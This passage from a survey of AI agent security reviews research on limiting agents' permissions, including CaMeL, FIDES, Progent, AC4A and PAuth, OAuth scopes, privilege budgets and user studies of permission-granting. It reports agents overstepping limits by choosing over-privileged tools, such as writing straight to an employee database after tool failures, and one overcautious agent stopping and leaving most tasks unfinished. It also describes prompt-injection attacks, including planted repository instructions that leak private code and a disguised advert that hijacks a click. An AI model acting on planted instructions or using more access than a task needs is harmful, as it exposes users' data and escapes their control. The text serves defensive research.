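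A better model should write better programs, but it can't do much when a policy forbids a necessary step. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies off but only 4 to 6 with them on. With policies on, the much stronger models did no better than the small Haiku 4.5, which completed 6.

The loss depends heavily on the kind of task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the agent has to read something before it can know which steps to take. Completing today's items on a to-do list is one example. If other people can add items, the agent would be taking instructions from untrusted text, which these designs are meant to prevent. A label shows who could have written an item, but not whether the user would want the agent to do it.

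| AgentDojo setting | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent, GPT-4o (2025) | FIDES with policies, GPT-4o (2025) | CaMeL with policies, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5% | 75% | 59% | 70% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 41% | 45% |
| Banking | 44% | 99% | 53% | 38% |
| Slack | 43% | 93% | 48% | 29% |

The last three columns show the share of tasks completed. The FIDES and CaMeL figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show which design is better. The largest gaps between these designs and the ordinary agent are in banking and Slack, where data-dependent tasks are common. Some failures are intentional. For example, FIDES refuses several banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, because an outsider could have written the file.

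Few travel tasks are data-dependent, and weak planning caused most of the problems there. CaMeL's policies blocked at most one travel task in the Haiku test, but half of the programs failed to complete their tasks. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

AgentDojo may overstate how well these designs work. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that can't follow any third-party instructions will probably do badly on AgentDyn.

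Compute use is a smaller problem, though Kolluri and colleagues say that deterministic defences use more tokens than filters and training. FIDES makes extra calls to the quarantined model, and its designers had not tried to make it efficient. CaMeL writes its program only once, while ELBA calls a model again as new data arrives and took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo. CaMeL may still waste computation when a policy rejects the last step of a long program. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension can apply 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool policies before the program starts, but most of the other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who currently has access to a shared file.

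### Attempts to recover the lost usefulness

Newer designs have recovered part of the loss. One of them, ELBA, completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies on, about twice as many as CaMeL. Its agents write programs in Haskell, whose type checker can reject a program that attempts a forbidden kind of action. Unlike CaMeL's planner, an ELBA agent can read some data before writing its next program. As it reads, its privileges fall to the level of the data's source, which is the rule David C recommended. With its policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 tasks, so enforcing them still reduces the number of tasks it completes by more than a third.

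Other researchers are trying to make the labels more precise. When a model reads ten documents and uses one, a cautious system applies the restrictions of all ten to the answer. These unnecessary restrictions, known as label creep, build up until the agent can do very little. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. In a test on AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than any of seven rival methods, and a policy using its labels let no attack through. However, it kept the labels on only "almost all" of the attack data. An estimate that is usually right would make the agent more useful, but the protection would again depend partly on a statistical judgment.

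*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coarser design, which attaches fixed labels to whole tools, agents and databases and applies policies to the paths that information takes between them. The paper reports that no attacks succeeded and that the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. Usefulness was measured on different benchmarks from CaMeL's, so the result doesn't show that CaMeL could have avoided its losses on Slack. Policies written for each task might also help, if the system can write them without relying on untrusted text.

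Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect this way, because a planner that can't see a page has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), written partly by two of CaMeL's designers, describes a system in which the planner writes a program with a branch for each likely situation. These programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work.

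Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that this planning doesn't prevent. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can deceive the model that reads the screen, so that the program takes the branch for closing a cookie notice and clicks on the advertisement. The branch is a legitimate part of the plan, but the attacker triggers it at the wrong time. CaMeL's policies are little help because the same click command might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

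Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that researchers usually judge these designs unfairly, by comparing a protected agent that must work alone with an unprotected one that may do anything. Real products often make the unprotected agent ask before each consequential action, so Kolluri and colleagues count the tasks an agent can complete without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every such action completed 24% of AgentDojo tasks unaided, while FIDES completed 50%. By this measure, the labels make the agent more useful, because software can approve many actions that would otherwise need a person.

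Their own design, Prudentia, raised the figure to 59%. It tells the planner about the labels and policies so that the planner can look for a plan they allow. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73% compared with 76%). On simple web tasks, such as commenting on a post, it needed no approvals and did at least as well as an unprotected agent with every model tested, and hidden text could no longer distract the planner.

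Some of the saving comes from asking users to approve data instead of actions. If a colleague's email contains ten jobs for the assistant, the user can endorse the email once and let the assistant do all ten. This makes a mistake more serious, because a user who overlooks one job planted by an attacker approves it with the rest. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would review the requests and stop the harmful ones, so their experiments measure how often users must decide but not how well they decide.

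## Access tokens and app permissions: granting only what a task needs

CaMeL and FIDES check an agent's calls in software that runs alongside the agent. Any such layer sits on top of the agent's access tokens, which often allow much more than the current task needs.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in repositories. If the user connects it with a classic personal access token that has the "repo" scope, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs reported that an instruction planted in a public repository could make an agent read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token limited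 to reading the public repository would have prevented the theft, but the user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

Sharma and Grossman (2026) point out in *AC4A* that a user who wants an agent to add one calendar event has to give it access to the whole calendar interface, so the agent may also be able to read and change all the other events. Ordinary apps also ask for more access than they need. *OAuthHub* (2026) analyzes 62 apps from Google's marketplace, including the scheduling service Doodle, which asks to download any of the user's calendars and edit events on all of them. Doodle needs only the times when the user is free and the ability to create events.

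### How OAuth and MCP produce broad grants

A user can create a GitHub token by hand, but most apps get theirs through OAuth, the standard behind the screen where a user approves an app's access to an account. The app sends the user to the service, which lists the scopes the app is requesting. If the user agrees, the service gives the app a token to include with every later request, so the app never receives the password. The service checks that the token covers the type of operation requested, but it has no way to check whether the user wanted that particular operation.

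*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces excess permissions to the limits of what a scope can express. If a user wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers. The permission doesn't specify the amount, the recipient or that there should be only one payment. A narrower scope, such as transfers of up to $500, would still let the agent send $499. Separate scopes for every amount, recipient and date would soon become too numerous to manage, and some values, such as "a quarter of my card balance", aren't known in advance. An OAuth extension can put exact values in a grant, but each call then needs its own grant, so the user in effect has to approve every step.

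Many agents reach these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools and often holds the credential those tools need. The protocol's guidance is to start with minimal scopes and request more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). However, developers have to build this behaviour themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that by default the frameworks control which tools an agent has but don't check whether each call is authorised. A customer-service agent with a refund tool could refund any customer any amount, unless its developer added a check.

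Excess permission is an old problem. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permission than they needed. A fixed workflow at least does much the same thing each time, whereas an agent chooses its own steps. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that organisations are adopting agents faster than they are updating their identity and permission systems.

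### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Broad grants matter more because agents don't reliably leave unneeded permissions unused. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 544 simulated scenarios across eight fields, including healthcare, databases and education. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which 6 of 11 agents often chose an over-privileged tool.

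Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six can complete the task alone. Two AI models and human reviewers checked this, because choosing a higher-privilege tool would be reasonable if the lower-privilege ones didn't work. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates and records the change, or bypass those checks by writing directly to the employee database.

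Yang and colleagues also made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. The agent had five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Tool failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one in another 13 after one lower-privilege tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed. None of these scenarios involved an attack.

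General safety training didn't stop models from using more access than a task needed, since refusing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing the least powerful way to carry out a harmless one. One method cut a Qwen model's harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7% on a separate test, but the model's over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in October 2026 and found that the original measure understates the problem. It doesn't count cases where the agent uses a powerful tool after each of the others has failed once, even though all of them would have worked on a second try. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18% of scenarios by the original measure, but it used a powerful tool at some point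 in 87%.

Parkinson and colleagues then labelled each tool with its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. With the labels alone, Qwen3.5-397B's over-privileged choices fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, but mostly because the model tried other tools first and escalated later. Adding an instruction to follow least privilege worked better. With both, the share of tasks the model completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, still only about half, and nothing in the test forced the model to comply.

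Caution can also make an agent less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but with the standard prompt it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the failures. A person might prefer this to an agent changing the employee database directly, but would still have to finish the task.

### Where to narrow access

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "add a dentist appointment on Tuesday". Designers can narrow the assistant's access at five levels:

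| Level | Broad access | Access for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Every calendar, mail and file tool | Tools for checking free times and creating events |
| Calls allowed now | Any call while the token is valid | One new event, during this task |
| Arguments, the details of a call | Any date, title and guests | Tuesday, "Dentist", no guests |
| Returned data | Full details of every event | Whether the user is free on Tuesday |
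| Sub-agents, to which the agent hands parts of the task | Everything the main agent can do | Only what the sub-agent's part requires |

Hiding tools is the simplest of these, but it's crude. An assistant that can see the tool for creating events could still create one on the wrong day, or invite a stranger and put private information in the invitation. Rules that restrict the tool's arguments can prevent both.

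Limits on returned data are easy to overlook. Doodle's website receives full calendar events, including titles and descriptions, and only then reduces them to the blocks of free time it displays. If an agent received the same data, the unneeded details would enter the model's context, where a planted instruction could lead the agent to misuse them.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system that sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before it reads any repository text or tool output. When the main agent delegates work, it requests permissions for the sub-agent, and these can't exceed the ceiling. A malicious file therefore can't raise the ceiling by getting the main agent to create a more powerful sub-agent.

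A sample policy for the dentist appointment might look like this. The request doesn't include a time, so the assistant first has to ask for one. The user answers "3 p.m. for an hour".

```
TASK     Add a dentist appointment on Tuesday 8 December 2026
EXPIRES  When the event exists, or after 10 minutes

ALLOW  check_availability
       when calendar = "Personal" and date = 2026-12-08
       return only "free" or "busy"

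ALLOW  create_event, once
       when calendar = "Personal"
        and title    = "Dentist"
        and start    = 2026-12-08 15:00
        and end      = 2026-12-08 16:00
        and guests   = none

DENY   everything else
SUB-AGENTS  none
```

The policy bans guests because a calendar invitation can carry data to an outsider. The final rule denies deletion, so the assistant can't remove another appointment to make room for the dentist. But if the user meant the following Tuesday, the policy will still enforce the wrong date.

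Nobody would write such permissions by hand for every small request. The research systems Progent, AC4A and PAuth produce them in different ways.

### Progent: rules checked at every call

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a policy with rules much like those above. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules, applies prohibitions before permissions, and blocks anything that no rule allows. A blocked agent receives an explanation and can try another approach.

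The policy can change as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The agent finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding permissions to read mail and send Slack messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to that name.

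Before a change takes effect, a program called an SMT solver, which checks logical formulas, compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Any other change needs approval. Limiting Slack messages to the user passes this test. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, and the policy-writing model falls for it, the added permission to send email will count as an expansion and need approval.

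Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss in completed tasks. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, an old model. Newer agents resist many of these attacks unaided, but Progent still helped the stronger ones in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4, where it cut the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

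The researchers obtained the 1.0% figure with a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore prevented nothing in that test, and the result depended on how well GPT-4o wrote policies. The first policy alone, without updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. Careful human review reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have few decisions to make, though each would matter.

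The AgentDojo test also allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start. Its results are therefore better evidence of how well Progent controls actions than of whether it keeps an agent from reading more than it needs.

### AC4A: permissions for parts of the user's data

In AC4A, the user grants permissions through a dashboard. Each application first arranges its data in a hierarchy. A calendar might use years, months and days, so that permission for December includes every day in December. Each permission combines a part of the hierarchy with an action, usually read, write or create. For the dentist appointment, the main permission would be:

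```
Year(2026)::Month(December)::Day(8)    create
```

Separating "create" from "write" lets an agent add calendar events without being able to change or delete existing ones. Sharma and Grossman give the example of an agent that is asked to find room for a meeting and deletes existing events to do so. A create-only permission prevents this even if the agent considers the deletions helpful.

When the agent makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call requires, and AC4A subtracts the ones the user has granted. If none remain, the call runs. Suppose the agent tries to read the events for 7, 8 and 9 December, but the user has granted access only to the first two days. The permission for 9 December remains, so AC4A refuses the call.

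AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that use a browser by linking parts of a web page to the data they show. It could let an agent see only Tuesday on a calendar page, whereas Chrome's origin sets allow or block whole sites. The application's developer has to define the hierarchy and link it correctly to every call and page element. Small leaks are still possible. For example, if an event on Tuesday is marked as repeating weekly, an agent with access only to that day also learns about next Tuesday.

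The dentist permission above is broader than the sample policy because it fixes the day but not the title, time or guests. An application could define finer categories, but users would have more to choose from. AC4A also depends on users granting the right permissions, which they may not do well.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that uses a calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. Such demonstrations can show that the design works with real services, but not how many attacks it would stop or how often it would hinder users.

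### PAuth: permissions taken from the request

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, treats the request itself as the authorisation. The user signs the text of the request, and every service involved receives a copy. Each service then works out for itself which calls to expect:

1. The service's own language model translates the request into a short program. It sees the request and the available tools, but no emails or web pages.
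2. Ordinary software extracts from the program the exact call that the service should receive, including any conditions.
3. When the agent makes a call, the service compares it with the expected one. If they differ, the service asks the user.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase bank account. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a $300 payment to Citi but questions a payment of $301 or a payment to anyone else. Citi digitally signs the balance to prove that the agent didn't invent it, and Chase checks the signature before calculating the quarter. As in CaMeL, each value carries a record of its origin, but here the services check it, so the protection works even if malware controls the agent.

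The researchers adapted AgentDojo's tasks, added a shopping service, and made 634 calls that departed from the user's request, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a budget limit. PAuth stopped all 634. Of the 100 legitimate tasks, 71 ran without a prompt and 29 needed the user's approval. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, all 100 ran without a prompt. The dentist request would need approval as written because it gives no time.

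PAuth and Progent were tested differently, so PAuth's perfect score doesn't mean it is safer. In Progent's test, attackers tried to deceive a working agent. In PAuth's test, researchers made the wrong calls directly, which tests the checking software well but not whether a user would notice a bad value in a prompt. Sharma and colleagues assume that users carefully review every request before submitting it.

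PAuth can also reveal private information to services that don't need it. If a user asks an agent to move $500 between accounts and to tell their landlord that the rent will be late because of a hospital stay, the bank receives the whole request, including the part about the hospital. Services also need new software to support PAuth, although an organisation can run a trusted intermediary for those that don't install it.

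*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to existing permissions. It arranges tool calls in a hierarchy of permission groups and looks for the smallest set that covers a task. But *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that there may not be a single smallest set. Suppose a calendar service offers one permission to create events on any calendar and another to do anything on one calendar. Either is enough for the dentist appointment, and neither includes the other. MiniScope chooses between such options by assigning each a penalty, so someone has to decide which unneeded access is worse.

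### Security, usefulness and delay

| | Progent | AC4A | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the permission | A model, from the request and later results | The user | Each service, from the signed request |
| Measured security | Attack success on AgentDojo: 39.9% without Progent, 1.0% with it. On ASB: 70.3% without, 3.9% with | Demonstrations, with no attack rate | Stopped all 634 wrong calls |
| Legitimate work blocked or interrupted | Little loss in completed tasks; 6% of policy updates needed approval | Any call outside the user's grants | No prompts for 100 fully specified tasks; prompts for 29 of the 100 original ones |
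| Main sources of delay | Model calls to write and update the policy, and any approvals | The user's time in the dashboard | One model translation per service at the start, and any prompts |

Delay is the hardest part to compare because Progent's main results cover attacks and completed tasks, while Sharma and colleagues report PAuth's overhead in money. PAuth adds $0.002 to $0.038 per task for each service involved, depending on the model, which is trivial for a bank transfer. Users would probably mind waiting for the software less than waiting for an approval, since an agent that asks for permission at 10 a.m. may not get an answer until lunch.

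*Ajar* (2026) measures how much unnecessary access a defence leaves open, which attack success and task completion rates don't show. It tests which unneeded calls the defence would allow and gives more weight to the more harmful ones. Of the five defences it compared on AgentDojo, two left almost the same amount of unnecessary access open, yet one completed 37 percentage points more tasks than the other. A designer can therefore lose a lot of usefulness for almost no extra protection. The amount left open also varied between runs with identical input, so the same request may not always produce the same permissions.

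### Tasks that nobody can scope in advance

The main objection to limiting permissions to a single task is that people often use agents for work they can't specify in advance. Someone who asks an assistant to "sort out my travel problems" doesn't know whether this will involve an airline, a hotel or an insurer. A narrow policy would block access the agent needs, while a broad one would protect very little. If a model writes the policy, it may misinterpret the request, or an attacker may manipulate it as they could the agent.

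Deception is the easier problem to address. The policy writer can write the policy before anyone opens an untrusted message, as Progent's does for the first policy and PAuth's does for the whole task. Later changes are more vulnerable because they depend on what the agent has read. Progent reduces this risk by first asking the model whether an update is needed, without showing it the latest tool result. If a planted instruction still gets into a proposed update, the solver can detect that the update expands the agent's permissions.

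Honest mistakes are still possible, but Sharma and colleagues argue that they will usually cause an unnecessary prompt, because a wrong rule would allow a theft only if it happened to match the attacker's exact amount and recipient. This argument is convincing for PAuth, which uses exact values, but less so for a system whose rules can include wildcards, because a model's small mistake of writing "any recipient" could have a large effect.

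When a request depends on a file or message, PAuth lets the agent look up the missing details and rewrite the request to include them. If the user asks it to email the third person in a contacts file, the agent can insert the address and highlight it for the user to confirm. The user then reviews one readable sentence instead of several technical approvals. However, if someone has tampered with the file, the user has to notice that the address is wrong.

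*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes letting permissions expand and contract during the task. An agent starts with a small baseline, and its owner sets an outer limit. Within that limit, the agent can borrow permissions for a short time, but borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly. In the paper's example, holding a read permission costs 1 unit a minute, a write permission 3 and an administrative one 9. A multiplier raises the price as the agent approaches a forbidden combination:

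s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the largest share of any forbidden combination that the session has already reached. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a session with one of the three properties pays 1.5 times the basic price, and one with two pays 3 times. Software refuses the third outright. The properties stay attached to the session after the permission expires, because the agent may still have in its context what it read.

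In a worked example, an agent fixing a failing build borrows permission to read the code, requests permission to write only after it finds the fault, and returns both permissions when it finishes. This uses 93 units of the budget and gives the agent write access for 6 minutes. Borrowing both permissions from the start for 20 minutes would have used 240 units. In another example, a planted instruction makes the agent borrow access to private repositories. The agent gets access to eight before reaching the budget limit, but it can't publish any of them because the rules forbid combining that access with permission to publish.

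These are calculations with chosen numbers, not test results. Parkinson's later experiment suggests that showing prices to an agent would help somewhat, but that the budget would need enforcement. The budget does address a weakness of checking calls one at a time. An assistant may have good reason to open any single client file, but not all 4,000 in an afternoon. Surapani and colleagues count limiting such accumulated access among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. Even with a budget, an agent can leak a file within seconds of opening it, so the paper recommends a ban or separate approval for each use where misuse would be irreversible.

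### Developers, deployers and everyone else

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. The brief divides responsibility for these protections among several groups. It asks developers of the underlying models to anticipate how others will use them, assess general risks and improve resistance to prompt injection. Deployers, who offer agents to users, can limit what a model can do if it is deceived by applying least-privilege access, sandboxes, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs.

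A company such as Microsoft or Google controls both the model's training and the assistant's permissions when it puts its own model in its own assistant. A small business that builds an agent on someone else's model can't retrain the model, but it can choose an access token with fewer permissions.

The brief also gives users a role, since the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant. It says they need help to understand the risks and to grant and withdraw access.

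It gives less attention to the services that agents connect to. It says that merchants and websites may be able to detect how much authority an agent has, but doesn't recommend that they offer narrower permissions. If a calendar service offers only full access or none, a deployer can add its own checks but can't obtain a narrower token. AC4A and PAuth both need either the service's cooperation or an intermediary that stands in for the service.

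According to the Frontier Model Forum, it is an open research question how to grant permissions only when a task needs them and revoke them immediately afterwards. It gives the example of an assistant that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day. The user has to renew the permission daily if it expires after each update, but otherwise the assistant has standing access to both the inbox and the calendar.

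## An experiment on how users set data permissions for an assistant

AC4A relies on users to grant the right permissions, and PAuth relies on them to review each request carefully. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested how well people make such choices. They had about 200 people train a simulated assistant to share their data, then built a model that predicts each person's permission decisions so that an assistant could ask less often.

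### The same problem on smartphones

Early versions of Android prompted users to accept all of an app's permissions before installing it. Later versions, like Apple's iOS, prompted them the first time an app tried to access a certain kind of data and applied their answer to every later request.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues compared two ways of asking for permission, at installation and on first use, with what people wanted. They installed a modified version of Android on 131 people's phones for an average of 32 days. Occasionally, the phone asked whether its owner would have allowed an access that an app had just made. The owners wanted to block 60% of these accesses. Asking at installation matched their wishes only 25% of the time, and asking on first use 84%. A person's first answer may not match what they want when the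 context changes. For example, someone who gives an app their location to get directions may not want the app to use it for advertising.

The researchers then trained a classifier on people's past answers, whether the app was visible on the screen, and habits such as locking the phone. It was right about 95% of the time and prompted the owner only when its confidence was low.

That study covered ten kinds of permission, while Wu and colleagues' covered 75 general types of data. A real assistant will keep encountering new types.

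### How the study worked

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 adults in the United States through the research recruitment service Prolific and removed two for invalid responses. The study took about 18 minutes and paid $4.20. Participants used a custom website to train a futuristic personal assistant in eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work and productivity, social life, and finance. A language model drafted the tasks, such as retrieving last year's tax details, and the researchers reviewed them.

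Participants first answered questions about their privacy concerns, which the researchers hoped would make them think as carefully as they would with a real assistant. In five questions, they chose the tools and data that the assistant would need for a task. Another 20 questions asked whether it could share particular data with a particular tool. There were four possible answers:

- Yes, always share.
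- Yes, but ask me next time.
- No, but ask me next time.
- No, never share.

Five of the 20 permission questions included data that the task didn't need, to imitate a mistake or an attack. Every permission question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

The researchers had listed the data each task needed. Sharing anything else counted as over-granting, and withholding listed data counted as under-granting. This makes the results easy to score, but it treats some sensible refusals as errors. For example, a parent who won't give a child's real name to an app is under-granting by this measure, even if a made-up name would work just as well.

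### Too much and too little

Of the participants, 97% over-granted at least once and 91% under-granted at least once. Nobody made the appropriate choice every time, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the data types they saw.

Wu and colleagues conclude that over-granting is much more common, and report that 90% of participants did it for at least 15.4% of requests. This can't mean 15.4% of all requests, because 18.7% of participants were right at least 90% of the time, so they over-granted on at most 10%. The figure may count only requests for unneeded data.

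A clearer picture comes from comparing what participants shared with what they thought the task needed:

| | Participant thought the task needed it | Participant thought the task didn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Task needed the data | Shared 89% of the time | Shared 67% of the time |
| Task didn't need the data | Shared 78% of the time | Shared 38% of the time |

People were much more willing to share data they believed was necessary, whether or not they were right. But even when they recognised that the data was unnecessary, they shared it 38% of the time. Better explanations of what a task needs would therefore reduce over-granting but not eliminate it.

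### Mistakes, context and attitudes

The assistant's mistakes seem to have made people more cautious. On ordinary questions, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once, compared with 74.4% on questions that included unneeded data. The percentage who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%.

The fall in "always share" is weak evidence because participants had fewer chances to choose it: there were only five questions with mistakes, compared with 15 ordinary ones. The rise in "never share" is more convincing because it happened despite the smaller number of questions. But some of that rise may come from people refusing the unneeded item without trusting the assistant any less on other requests.

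Context strongly affected participants' choices. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of finance requests. Health and fitness had the second-highest rate, 48.9%, which is surprising for such private information. Choices also varied within a domain. In travel, the rate was 50.8% for a weather tool but 17.8% for cloud storage, which the assistant used to fetch documents such as passport scans.

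Participants' choices also depended on the type of data. They withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time and a Social Security number 46.3% of the time when the task needed that information. They were much less careful with data that sounded harmless. They over-granted the name of a Slack workspace in 88.9% of cases, perhaps because they weren't sure whether the tool needed it.

People who described themselves as more privacy-conscious chose "never share" more often, but those who said a particular domain worried them did not always share less in it. Those who named travel as a worrying domain chose "always share" for 20.3% of travel requests, compared with 36.0% among all participants. For finance, the two figures were almost the same.

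### What a simulation can't show

The rates in this study may not carry over to real assistants, because sharing and refusing had no real consequences. No real data left anyone's account, and no booking failed because a participant withheld a passport number. The warnings and the opening questions about privacy probably made participants more careful than usual, so real over-granting could be worse. On the other hand, people may guard their actual bank details more closely than details in a story. An 18-minute session also can't show whether participants would still read the permission questions after six months, or how often they would change their minds.

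A later experiment also found that people approve more than a task requires. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time.

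Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who decided on every action, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach, mostly because they approved it when asked. It isn't clear why, and Yan's simulation had no real consequences either. Still, setting rules in advance doesn't help much if people postpone the decision by choosing "ask".

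### Predicting the next answer

Wu and colleagues noticed that many participants answered consistently, especially within a domain, and often agreed with one another. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since most people allowed most requests. The researchers used these patterns to build a predictor with two parts.

The first part uses collaborative filtering, the method that online shops use to recommend products based on what similar customers bought. It represents each user and each request as a list of numbers learned from everyone's past answers, and calculates

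score = u · r = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + …

where u is the user's list and r is the request's. A score above a chosen cut-off means "share". This part can't handle a type of data that it hasn't seen before.

The second part is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Its prompt contains the user's age group, education and gender, their experience with AI, their attitude to privacy and their earlier decisions. It also includes the collaborative filter's recommendations, but only those made with high confidence. The model answers "share" or "don't share" and gives a confidence score.

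The researchers tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, always on questions it hadn't learned from. Its predictions matched the participant's answer 85.1% of the time. Limiting it to predictions with a confidence of at least 0.91 raised accuracy to 94.4% but reduced coverage to 25.9% of requests.

With no earlier decisions to learn from, the predictor was 66.9% accurate. Participants had allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so always answering "share" would have been more accurate. Decisions from only one to four tasks raised the predictor's accuracy to 77.7%.

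The table applies these rates to 100 requests, of which the user would allow 69 and refuse 31:

| Method | Questions to the user | Wrong decisions | Data shared against the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always share | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Predict everything, no history | 0 | About 33 | About 9 |
| Predict everything, full history | 0 | About 15 | About 5 |
| Predict only when confident | 74 | 1 or 2 | Not reported separately |

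Even without history, the predictor would prevent most of the unwanted sharing that "always share" allows, but it would also refuse many requests the user wanted to allow. The confident version makes few errors, but the user must still answer about three-quarters of the questions.

The test was also easier than real use. It included only "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of participants' choices on average. For the rest, participants wanted the assistant to ask again, and their decisions in those cases may be harder to predict.

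*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) supports the finding that a model needs a person's past decisions to predict new ones. The study reused answers from 200 of the participants and gave newer models details such as their experience with AI and privacy attitudes, but none of their earlier decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the participant's answer from the four options 42.7% of the time. Picking the most common answer to each question was right 54.0% of the time, although that method had the advantage of using the participants' actual answers. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference across the five studies the paper examined.

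### One wrong prediction

Suppose a user has told an assistant to always share travel dates with a booking service and fitness goals with a health app, but never to share a bank account number. The user then asks it to arrange a first date through a dating app, and the app requests the name of the user's employer.

If the collaborative filter represents the user as (2, 1) and the request as (1, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. With a cut-off of 1.5, the filter recommends sharing. If that recommendation counts as confident, the language model receives it along with the user's history, which contains only one refusal, for a bank account. The model outputs "share" with a confidence of 0.93, and the assistant sends the employer's name without asking the user.

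The user would have refused because they didn't want a stranger to know where they work. The assistant can't take the information back, and the user may not find out until the stranger mentions it. In the study, the predictor allowed 28.6% of the requests for employment details that participants had refused. Wu and colleagues also found that the language model tended to follow the collaborative filter's recommendations even when they were wrong.

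Wrongly refusing access to data usually does less harm than wrongly granting it. If the assistant withholds a passport number, the flight booking stalls until the user supplies it. The predictor often made this error with some sensitive data. It refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that participants had allowed, and an assistant that did this would be of little use for making purchases.

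### A classifier inside the permission system

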